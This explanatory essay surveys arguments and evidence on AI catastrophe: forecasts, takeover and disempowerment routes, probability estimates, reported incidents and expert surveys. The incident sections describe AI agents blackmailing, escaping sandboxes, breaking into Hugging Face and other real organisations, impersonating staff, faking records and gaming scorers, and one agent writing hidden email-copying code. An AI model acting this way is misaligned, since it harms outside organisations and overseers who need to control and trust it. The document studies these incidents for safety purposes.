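### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad gives several reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion. He argues that good ideas get harder to find. For example, doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the usual rate came to require about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He also argues that a process can go no faster than its slowest essential part, and that chips and energy are finite. Finally, exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, as in chess. He adds that a claim of such extraordinary growth needs strong evidence, which he says its proponents had not supplied.

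Cunningham and colleagues agree with much of this. They note that in industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has needed ever more research effort. But that effort came from people, who can't be copied. If AI does the research, effort can grow as fast as AI improves and companies add chips. Ideas would still get harder to find, so the pace of progress would depend on whether research effort grew faster than the difficulty of finding them.

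Thorstad's point about computing power is weaker against their model, which already assumes that each extra index point needs a fixed percentage more computing power. His point about bottlenecks is stronger, though nobody has measured how tight they are. He was also arguing against growth that continues until machines are far beyond human ability. Physical limits mean that growth must stop eventually, but not necessarily at a level that is safe for people.

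### What METR found at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on whether the loop has started is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Its researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic looking at internal data and interviewing staff. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

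This report is a much better source than a press release, but it has serious weaknesses. Anthropic had the right to redact it, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that details of what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. That may be true, but the redactions leave readers unable to check the result.

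Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledges two further limits. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate real improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a secondary account, says the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.

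Staff reports are even weaker evidence. In informal polls, employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double the figure they gave for an earlier model a few months before. If the doubling were accurate and the newer model scored less than five points higher on the index, each point would correspond to a productivity gain of more than 15%, and Anthropic would have passed Cunningham's threshold.

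But METR gave the polls very little weight, because employees put little effort into their answers and individual productivity is different from company productivity. A 12-fold gain for each employee but only a twofold gain for the company suggests that the employees are exaggerating, that something else is slowing the work, or both. In its May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research, METR (2026) had already criticised the company for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

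A company can also double its pace without starting a self-sustaining acceleration. A tool that makes everyone twice as fast, for example, doubles the company's pace once but doesn't keep increasing it. Anthropic has also been adding staff and chips, which Cunningham's condition holds fixed. So METR's finding doesn't contradict the paper's conclusion that the loop was still too weak to sustain itself, although it makes that conclusion less certain.

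### The AI Futures forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, took METR's finding as a reason to expect the explosion very soon. The group had changed its dates several times:

- In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and, in one of its endings, goes on to kill nearly everyone.
- In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had.
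- In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median date for that milestone had moved forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.
- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, made only small changes.
- In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

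They define a superhuman AI researcher as one so good that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human team in the world without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

They estimated these dates in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Other simple extrapolations, including one from Anthropic's own figures on automated tasks, give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They also ran their full model and kept only the runs that matched METR's finding. The median date from those runs was February 2027.

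These methods are less independent than they look, because several of them were influenced by the group's reading of METR's report, which was that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. At the low end of METR's range, AI would have sped up progress only about 1.2-fold. The full model also has a poor record of predicting the speed-up. Even in its most aggressive version, the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7-fold by November was below 4%. The group acknowledges this, and adds that it published in a hurry and may have made errors.

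Zvi Mowshowitz is very worried about AI, but in his blog post *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and thinks some people are overreacting. He reports that Paul Christiano, by contrast, thinks a takeover is possible within six to twelve months.

The group deserves credit for giving dates that events can prove wrong, and for moving them both earlier and later. But a forecast that moves this far because of one report about one company doesn't justify confidence about 2027, though the report does make the possibility hard to dismiss.

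### From better research to control of the world

A fast loop would give an AI, or the company that owns it, a large lead in AI research. To take control, the AI would need to turn that lead into power over people. *AI 2027* describes one way this could happen (quoted in Wennerberg, 2026, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*). The AI secretly infects the populations of major cities with biological weapons, triggers the weapons with a chemical spray, and sends drones to kill the survivors.

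For this to work, the AI must be good at biology, logistics and manufacturing, and people must have given it access to laboratories and robots. Skill at AI research doesn't guarantee any of this. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration in narrow abilities is more likely in the near term than one in broad abilities. The narrow kind would mostly affect tasks that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. They add that narrow progress could lead to broader abilities, for instance if the AI discovered how to learn new skills from very few examples.

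An AI that was superhuman only at software could still break into computers, steal money and pay people to do physical work for it. It is doubtful whether that would be enough to defeat every government. Rapid AI progress would help it, because safeguards take time to build and a developer with a small lead could gain abilities far beyond those of any rival.

### AI as Normal Technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute this whole account in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count even important technologies such as electricity and the internet as normal, and they expect AI to change the world over decades while people stay in charge.

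"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and institutions to adopt those products. Each step has its own limits on speed. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric power because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise work. Mistakes can do serious harm in fields such as medicine, so adoption is slower still there. One of the paper's examples is a tool that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool turned out to miss two-thirds of cases.

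They also think people overrate what intelligence can achieve without power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. Humans dominate the Earth because of their tools and institutions, and they can add AI to those tools. Sometimes more intelligence hardly helps. The paper predicts, for example, that AI will not forecast elections much better than trained people do, because elections depend partly on chance. An AI would also have to do well in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with major ones, so a dangerous fault would probably show up early.

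They recommend resilience, which means preparing society to prevent, absorb and recover from many kinds of harm. This includes fixing insecure software, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. They oppose limiting advanced AI to a few approved companies, because that would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one company failed.

#### Replies

The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, replied that people had adopted chatbots quickly even in medicine and law, often without waiting for their institutions to approve. A more basic reply is that an intelligence explosion would not need the rest of the economy to adopt AI, because it could happen inside a few companies that write their own software and adopt their own tools immediately.

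Trying AI in minor jobs before trusting it with more can expose an AI that is careless or misunderstands its instructions, but an AI that behaved well in order to win trust would pass the same trials. Resilience works best when harm comes slowly or in small pieces, so that people can learn from one failure before the next.

In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it became much more capable, and that a strong form of AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. That narrowed the dispute to whether such a system was coming soon.

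#### The thesis after 2026

The claim about slow adoption has held up fairly well. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of over 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. At least 20 American data-centre projects were also cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, spoke in January of the "enormous inertia" of the real world, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026).

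The thesis looks weaker for AI research itself. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding work grew 100-fold in six months. The figure is self-reported and measures use rather than results, but it doesn't look like slow adoption. METR's doubling at Anthropic also seems to be evidence against slow adoption. Transformer's newsletter article *The unseen acceleration* (2025) had already suggested that AI seems normal to most people because they never see its effect on programming.

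Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform hospitals or replace most workers by 2028, but it is much less reassuring about what happens inside AI companies.

### Losing control without a takeover

Some routes to catastrophe don't need an explosion, or even an AI that wants power.

#### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues set out one such route in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They begin by arguing that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, but also because institutions need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. A government that mistreats its people too badly risks strikes, emigration and mutiny.

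If AI did nearly all work better and more cheaply than people, humanity could lose control without anyone intending it. Firms that kept human managers would lose to firms that didn't. The state would come to draw its taxes from AI companies rather than from wages, and to rely on AI for its police and army, so it would have less need to keep citizens content. AI would also produce most of the news and entertainment, which would weaken people's ability to object. Each change would make the others harder to reverse, because citizens who had lost economic power would have less political power to regain it.

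One objection is that people who own obedient AIs could tell them to protect human interests. Pensioners, for example, do no paid work but still do well because they have savings and votes. The reply is that pensioners live in a state that depends on working people, many of whom are their children or expect to retire themselves. Owners who tell their AIs to put human welfare first may also lose business to owners who put profit first. People do sometimes solve coordination problems like this, as they did with child labour and ozone-damaging chemicals.

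The mechanism is plausible, and parts of it resemble what happens in oil-rich states whose rulers need little from their citizens. But Norway has oil and a healthy democracy, so the outcome is not inevitable. The argument is weakest on permanence, which requires both that people would fail to act while they still could and that no later generation could recover control.

#### Accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover, from an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it cannot survive a shock it would once have withstood. For example, fake videos could destroy trust in the news, automated hacking could make banks and power grids unreliable, and job losses could turn voters against their governments. If a war or severe blackout followed, people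 might no longer have institutions that could organise a recovery.

The world Kulveit describes could end up rich and orderly, while the one Kasirzadeh describes collapses. Kasirzadeh's account also connects present harms with existential risk, although many writers treat the two as rival concerns. However, societies have collapsed many times, and people have rebuilt. Her case is strongest if every country comes to depend on the same few AI systems, because then all of them could collapse together, with none able to help the others rebuild.

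#### Misuse

People could also use an obedient AI to cause a catastrophe. In 2022 researchers at a drug-discovery company reported that they had reversed software designed to avoid toxic molecules so that it looked for them. In under six hours it proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of them, and making them would have been harder than finding them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its anthrax attack harmed nobody and its sarin attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed 13 people.

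The worry is that AI could give many more people the skill to release a deadly virus. Suppose one person in ten million would do so if they could. If 10,000 people have the ability, there is about a 0.1% chance that at least one of them would use it. If AI gives the ability to 100 million people, we should expect about ten to use it. This assumes that AI companies fail to block such requests and that laboratories will supply anyone. Defences at either point could greatly reduce the number. Even a terrible pandemic would probably leave survivors in remote places, so this kind of misuse is more likely to cause a huge disaster than extinction.

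Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. A ruler who used AI to do their jobs would remove that check and the usual way in which dictatorships end. Cunningham and colleagues note that very rapid change could give political elites a temporary surge of power that they could use to capture institutions.

### Carlsmith's calculation

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith tried to quantify the danger from AI that seeks power against its makers' wishes. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking, science and military strategy, and that can make plans and understand how power would help them. He gave a probability to each of six premises, assuming each time that the earlier ones were true.

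| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of the systems in use do seek power in this way, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
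| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The answer is about 5%. It leaves out misuse and gradual disempowerment, except where AI systems seek power of their own accord.

Small disagreements about the premises can change the total probability a lot. Someone impressed by the progress of 2026 might raise the first premise to 95%. If she was also more pessimistic about what training produces, she might raise the third to 60%, which would bring the total to 11.3%. Someone else might keep Carlsmith's first figure but halve the third and fifth to 20% each, which gives 1.3%. No experiment so far could settle which of them is right. In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note saying his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

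#### Whether long chains mislead

Yudkowsky argues that calculations like this tend to come out too low, partly because people are reluctant to give probabilities close to 100%. He calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy. If six premises each have a 95% chance of being true, given the ones before, the chance that all six are true is 74%, but a cautious person who gives each one 80% gets 26%. People may also forget to assume that the earlier premises are true when they estimate the later ones, and they may overlook other ways to reach the same outcome. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver had listed six hurdles and given Trump a 50% chance of clearing each.

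It is hard to estimate the probability of Carlsmith's fifth premise while properly assuming the earlier ones. We have to imagine a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power. The AIs are evidently capable and the precautions have failed, which should raise our estimate. But people have also had a very clear warning, which should lower it.

The opposite bias also exists: a vivid story about a takeover can seem likelier than it is because the listener doesn't notice how many things have to happen. Breaking the story into premises makes those steps visible. One can also build a chain of premises for survival. Suppose survival requires that researchers learn to align AI, that every leading company uses their methods, that nobody steals an unsafe model, and that governments keep the peace in the meantime. If each premise has a 70% chance, multiplying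 them gives humanity a 24% chance of survival.

Splitting the argument into six premises can still produce a high probability. Carlsmith asked other researchers to review his report and give their own probabilities for each premise. Soares's combined probability was at least 77%, and Thorstad's was 0.00002%.

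## What tests and incidents with AI systems show

Soares and Thorstad disagree partly about how AI systems will behave. Researchers can already check whether today's systems deceive people, pursue aims nobody gave them, or act without permission. The results are evidence about whether training produces the goals developers intend, which is the most important premise in the argument about motives. These results can't show whether a future system could defeat humanity, because that depends on abilities no existing system has.

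Rates of misbehaviour are easy to misread. Suppose an AI misbehaves in one run out of 1,000. A test of 100 runs will miss this about 90% of the time, but a company that starts 20,000 runs should expect about 20 cases. A rate of 50% in a situation designed to provoke misbehaviour, however, may be weak evidence of how often the AI misbehaves in ordinary use.

### Laboratory tests

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, probably the best-known test of 2025, put 16 AI models from several companies in charge of email at invented firms. In one version, the emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs.

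The main criticism is that the scenario is artificial. The researchers supplied both the threat and the blackmail material, and left the model few other ways to avoid being replaced. A model may also notice that it is being tested. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded it was in a test. So noticing a test can make a model look safer than it is, even if the artificial scenario makes it look more dangerous.

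Anthropic's newer test, Siren, uses more routine tasks. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), the agent works inside one of 26 sandboxes, which are closed computing environments. The researchers deliberately weaken the sandbox and leave something tempting just outside it, such as a file of passwords. An agent that gets out lands in a second sandbox, where it can do no damage. Across more than 1,700 scenarios, recent Claude models looked outside the sandbox, or reached for something there, 21–32% of the time, but they rarely misused what they found. That rate fell to about 2% or less when the instructions described the sandbox and its rules.

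The higher figure includes cases where a model merely looked, so it overstates serious misconduct. ETV Bharat also gives rates for individual models, from 25.8% for Mythos 5 to 0.6–1.6% for the newest ones. These rates don't fit the range in Anthropic's announcement and may measure something narrower. Anthropic credits the improvement to extra training against rule-breaking. If that training used situations like the ones in the test, a low score shows that the models learned to follow the rules in such situations, but not that they will follow them in situations nobody anticipated.

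Another experiment got out of control in October 2026. The research company Trajectory Labs had told AI agents to obtain the official answers to mathematics problems that supposedly belonged to a collection owned by the research organisation Epoch AI, but the problems did not exist. It had also told the agents repeatedly never to stop or give up. *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account on andreyex.ru, reports that about 40 agents began probing Epoch's live website for administrators' passwords and private records, and that some posed as staff. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognised the copy and went back to the real site. Trajectory Labs said the model was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this.

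These prompts were leading, since an agent ordered never to give up on an impossible task has no acceptable way to finish. But nobody told the agents to break in or impersonate anyone, and an impatient customer could easily write a similar prompt.

Models also differ greatly in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan measures reward hacking (another name for specification gaming). Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, across 25 scenarios, to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Astra, which had the lowest rate, is a version of OpenAI's flagship, so cheating doesn't simply increase with ability. It is harder to tell whether Astra is honest or just good at spotting tests.

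### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, is in one way more informative than these tests, because nobody set it up to find out whether AI agents would misbehave.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent gets a program with a particular flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret piece of text called a flag. OpenAI switched off its usual filters to measure the models' full ability, and tried to seal the agents off from the internet and from one another. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public with filters on.

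The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives this sequence:

- In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software packages. One of the first asked for a missing file.
- On 26 June, agents took administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue.
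- On 4 July the store crashed under the traffic. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs, and resumed testing on 7 July.
- On 8 July, agents found a new way to exchange messages and a new route to the internet.
- Between 10 and 13 July, they used login details that people had left exposed online, together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to take over some of its servers and copy private data and code.
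- On 19 July, OpenAI noticed agents interfering with its own research systems. The next day it connected its agents with the attack, which Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July.

Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts. When they describe what an agent believed or wanted, they mostly mean what it wrote in those notes.

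#### What the agents were after

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task. But they had read the academic paper about ExploitGym and assumed that a scorer would examine the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. To get a good score, they tried to fool this scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how the scorer worked. No such scorer existed. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags.

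OpenAI's simpler explanation is that the agents tried to cheat by finding the solutions online. The investigators also found this motive but thought it less important. They had an AI classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified about 60 as mainly trying to understand the scorer and about 30 as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. Under either explanation, the agents broke into another company to score well.

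Many of the agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part, and a third vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it would have been manipulative. But more than 90% of the agents active on the message board at the height of the attack joined in. The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did so.

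Some of this resembles what the theory of instrumental goals predicts. Of the 100 agents that the AI classified, 66 showed a broader interest in passwords or computing infrastructure, which could help with many tasks. The agents' behaviour around survival fits the theory less well. Some agreed to experiments that would probably end their own runs, on the grounds that their own scores were already lost and the results would help the others. An agent pursuing only its score would have no reason to keep running once that score was lost, but it would also have no reason to help the others.

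OpenAI thinks the cooperation came from training its models to work in teams. If so, the agents learned to cooperate in one setting and continued in another where OpenAI did not want it, which would be a case of goal misgeneralisation.

#### Faked records

About 7% of the transcripts contained fake records of what an agent had done. All the examples the investigators found were small trials, and the agents said they were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people. But some agents put innocent-sounding descriptions on malicious material they submitted to Hugging Face, which could have misled its staff.

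OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that reach its graders and monitors. But the investigators found altered output in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless they concern different logs.

#### Why it happened

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. Its figures support the point about impossible tasks. No model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. On average, an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as one that some model had solved. Agents that had longer to work were also more likely to join the board.

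But OpenAI also found that its training had accidentally rewarded this kind of behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it, and received the reward. Over one of the training runs that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed off-limits parts of their environment. This is strong evidence that ordinary training can teach an AI something its makers did not intend and may discover only after an accident.

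The investigation had serious limits. Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the records, and they warn that it often made mistakes and may have been too charitable to the agents. OpenAI also had the right to redact non-public information. The agreed scope excluded whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which people worried about extinction would most want to know.

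### Incidents at Anthropic and in a British government test

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Claude had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that provided the tests, although it had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no such access.

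Three models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that the targets were real:

- Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on.
- Mythos 5 wrote that publishing a booby-trapped software package would be wrong if the internet were real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation and published it. The package ran on 15 real systems.
- An unreleased newer model broke into a company, worked out that it was real, and stopped.

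Six of 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500, but that may understate how often Claude misbehaves when it has the chance. The review covered runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and Anthropic doesn't say in how many of those runs Claude came across a real company's systems.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise. AISI counted 19 actions by agents against real people or organisations, spread across ten of the runs. Nine of those ten runs used Mythos 5, which acted this way in about 21% of its 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to accept the code.

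Faulty instructions had led some agents to believe that the exercise had no legitimate solution. Others acted this way even though they had what they needed to solve it legitimately. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. AISI found no resulting harm and does not yet know when the agents understood that they were dealing with the real world.

In August METR (2026) reported that a first scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. But The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had collected 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. The problem is therefore not limited to one company, but the list can't be used to estimate how common it is, because nobody knows how many runs went well or how many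 failures went unnoticed.

### Early signs or ordinary failures

Anthropic describes its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software and set-up around a model). There is a similar case for blaming OpenAI's security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that the company missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its agents were getting out of their test environments. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". On this reading, companies set agents hacking tasks, turned off the filters and failed to contain them. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier describes AISI's case as "genie behavior", a term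 that fits a machine that does what it was asked in a way nobody wanted.

Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that Stuart Russell told a conference in November, "We are already seeing significant loss of control events happening." Whether he is right depends partly on how loss of control is defined. The International AI Safety Report requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly, but OpenAI shut down most use of the research model within days of noticing the problem. A United Nations scientific panel requires only that people be unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop the system. OpenAI's agents arguably met that definition for a while in July.

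The two readings are partly compatible, since an incident can involve both poor security and bad behavior by the models. Bad configuration explains much of what happened at Anthropic, where the models had false information about where they were. It explains less at OpenAI, where the agents had instructions to use only the intended flaw and discussed this rule at length while looking for ways around it. In Siren, stating the rules nearly eliminated the problem, but Siren's agents had ordinary tasks rather than impossible ones.

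The evidence for the more alarming reading is also incomplete. The agents at OpenAI spent days trying to pass a test, but an AI that took control of the world would need aims that lasted much longer and a reason to keep people from ever regaining control. None of these reports describes an agent with such aims, although the investigations were not designed to rule them out.

If the incidents were ordinary failures, they should become rare once companies seal their test environments, check that tasks are solvable, state the rules and watch what agents do, and they should stay rare as models improve. OpenAI has some early evidence for this. When it repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses in its coding product, attacks on systems outside the task fell to under 1% of their earlier rate.

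If these incidents were early signs of the predicted danger, we would expect each repair to work only until more capable agents find another gap. We would also expect misconduct to spread from hacking tests to everyday work, and agents to increasingly hide it from people as well as from scorers. In early July, the agents found a new way onto the internet the day after OpenAI resumed testing, which fits the first prediction.

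Evidence published since October is mixed. The newest Claude models did better on Siren. But according to Hindustan Times, OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that one of its agents had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects this was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions, but isn't sure. As reported, writing the programs doesn't look like a shortcut to finishing a task, so it is harder to explain as genie behaviour.

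Lower rates of misbehaviour in tests will not be enough to show that models behave well outside them, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would produce them too. Outsiders need to see how models behave in ordinary use and be free to publish what they find. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's account of this danger for METR using only the company's own report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees now have access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk staff, and may publish their findings on risks and incidents without the company's approval, subject to limited redactions.

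## What surveys of experts and forecasters show

Researchers can't determine how likely a catastrophe is by testing today's AI systems, so some have asked people who know the field to estimate it. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the largest series of these surveys. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the latest round.

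AI Impacts published the latest answers in September 2026 but collected them in December 2024, so they don't reflect any effect of this summer's events on opinion. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, describes the method. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 researchers who had published in one of six leading AI conferences or journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

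### What AI researchers say about extinction

In its surveys, AI Impacts asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the 2023 survey. In the 2024 survey, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

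The mean is higher than the median because a few people give very high answers. Suppose ten researchers answer 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 5, 10, 30 and 90%. The median is 5%, but the mean is 15.4%. If the most pessimistic researcher had said 20% instead of 90%, the mean would fall to 8.4% and the median would still be 5%. The median better reflects what a typical researcher thinks, but a reader who has no idea which of the ten to believe should arguably use the mean.

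The change was smaller than the doubling of the median suggests, since the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% as soon as more than half of them say 10% or more, as 51% did in 2024.

Wording also affects the answers. In 2023, AI Impacts asked several versions of the question, and the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance ranged from 38% to 51%. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the median was 5% for every version except the one about extinction caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, where it was 10%. Extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI for any reason, so this version may have raised the answers by giving people a specific story to imagine.

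Answers about dates vary much more with the wording of the question. In the 2024 round, the median researcher gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. In 2023 the two dates were 2047 and 2116, and a commentary, *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, says the contrast makes no sense. That seems right, since occupations consist of tasks. Rewording the question moves the answer by more than 50 years, so researchers evidently don't have firm estimates of the date, and they have even less to go on when they estimate the chance of extinction.

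Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the extinction question. AI Impacts replies that it also asked all respondents about the chance of "extremely bad outcomes", with extinction only as an example, and got a similar median. This answers part of the objection. But that question asked respondents to divide 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, and people tend to assign some probability to every option listed.

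#### Who answers, and what else worries them

The low response rate is probably a bigger problem. If the 10% who replied gave an average of 18%, and the other 90% would have averaged 5%, the average for everyone contacted would be about 6%. AI Impacts has looked for bias by comparing groups of researchers, but this can't show whether the more worried people within each group were more likely to reply.

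*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much self-selection can matter in an extreme case. It put nearly the same question to people attending an event about AI risk at Harvard, and their mean answer before the event began was 50.5%. The AI Impacts survey could also be biased toward low estimates. The researchers who ran it think they reached too few people at the leading AI companies, some of whom are very worried, because those companies now publish less in the places where AI Impacts looks for people to survey.

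A researcher can also give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something else. In the 2024 round, 83% said that AI's help in spreading false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which just 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. Researchers also disagree about how fast AI should develop. When asked what pace would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster than the current pace, 34% chose slower, and 29% chose the current pace.

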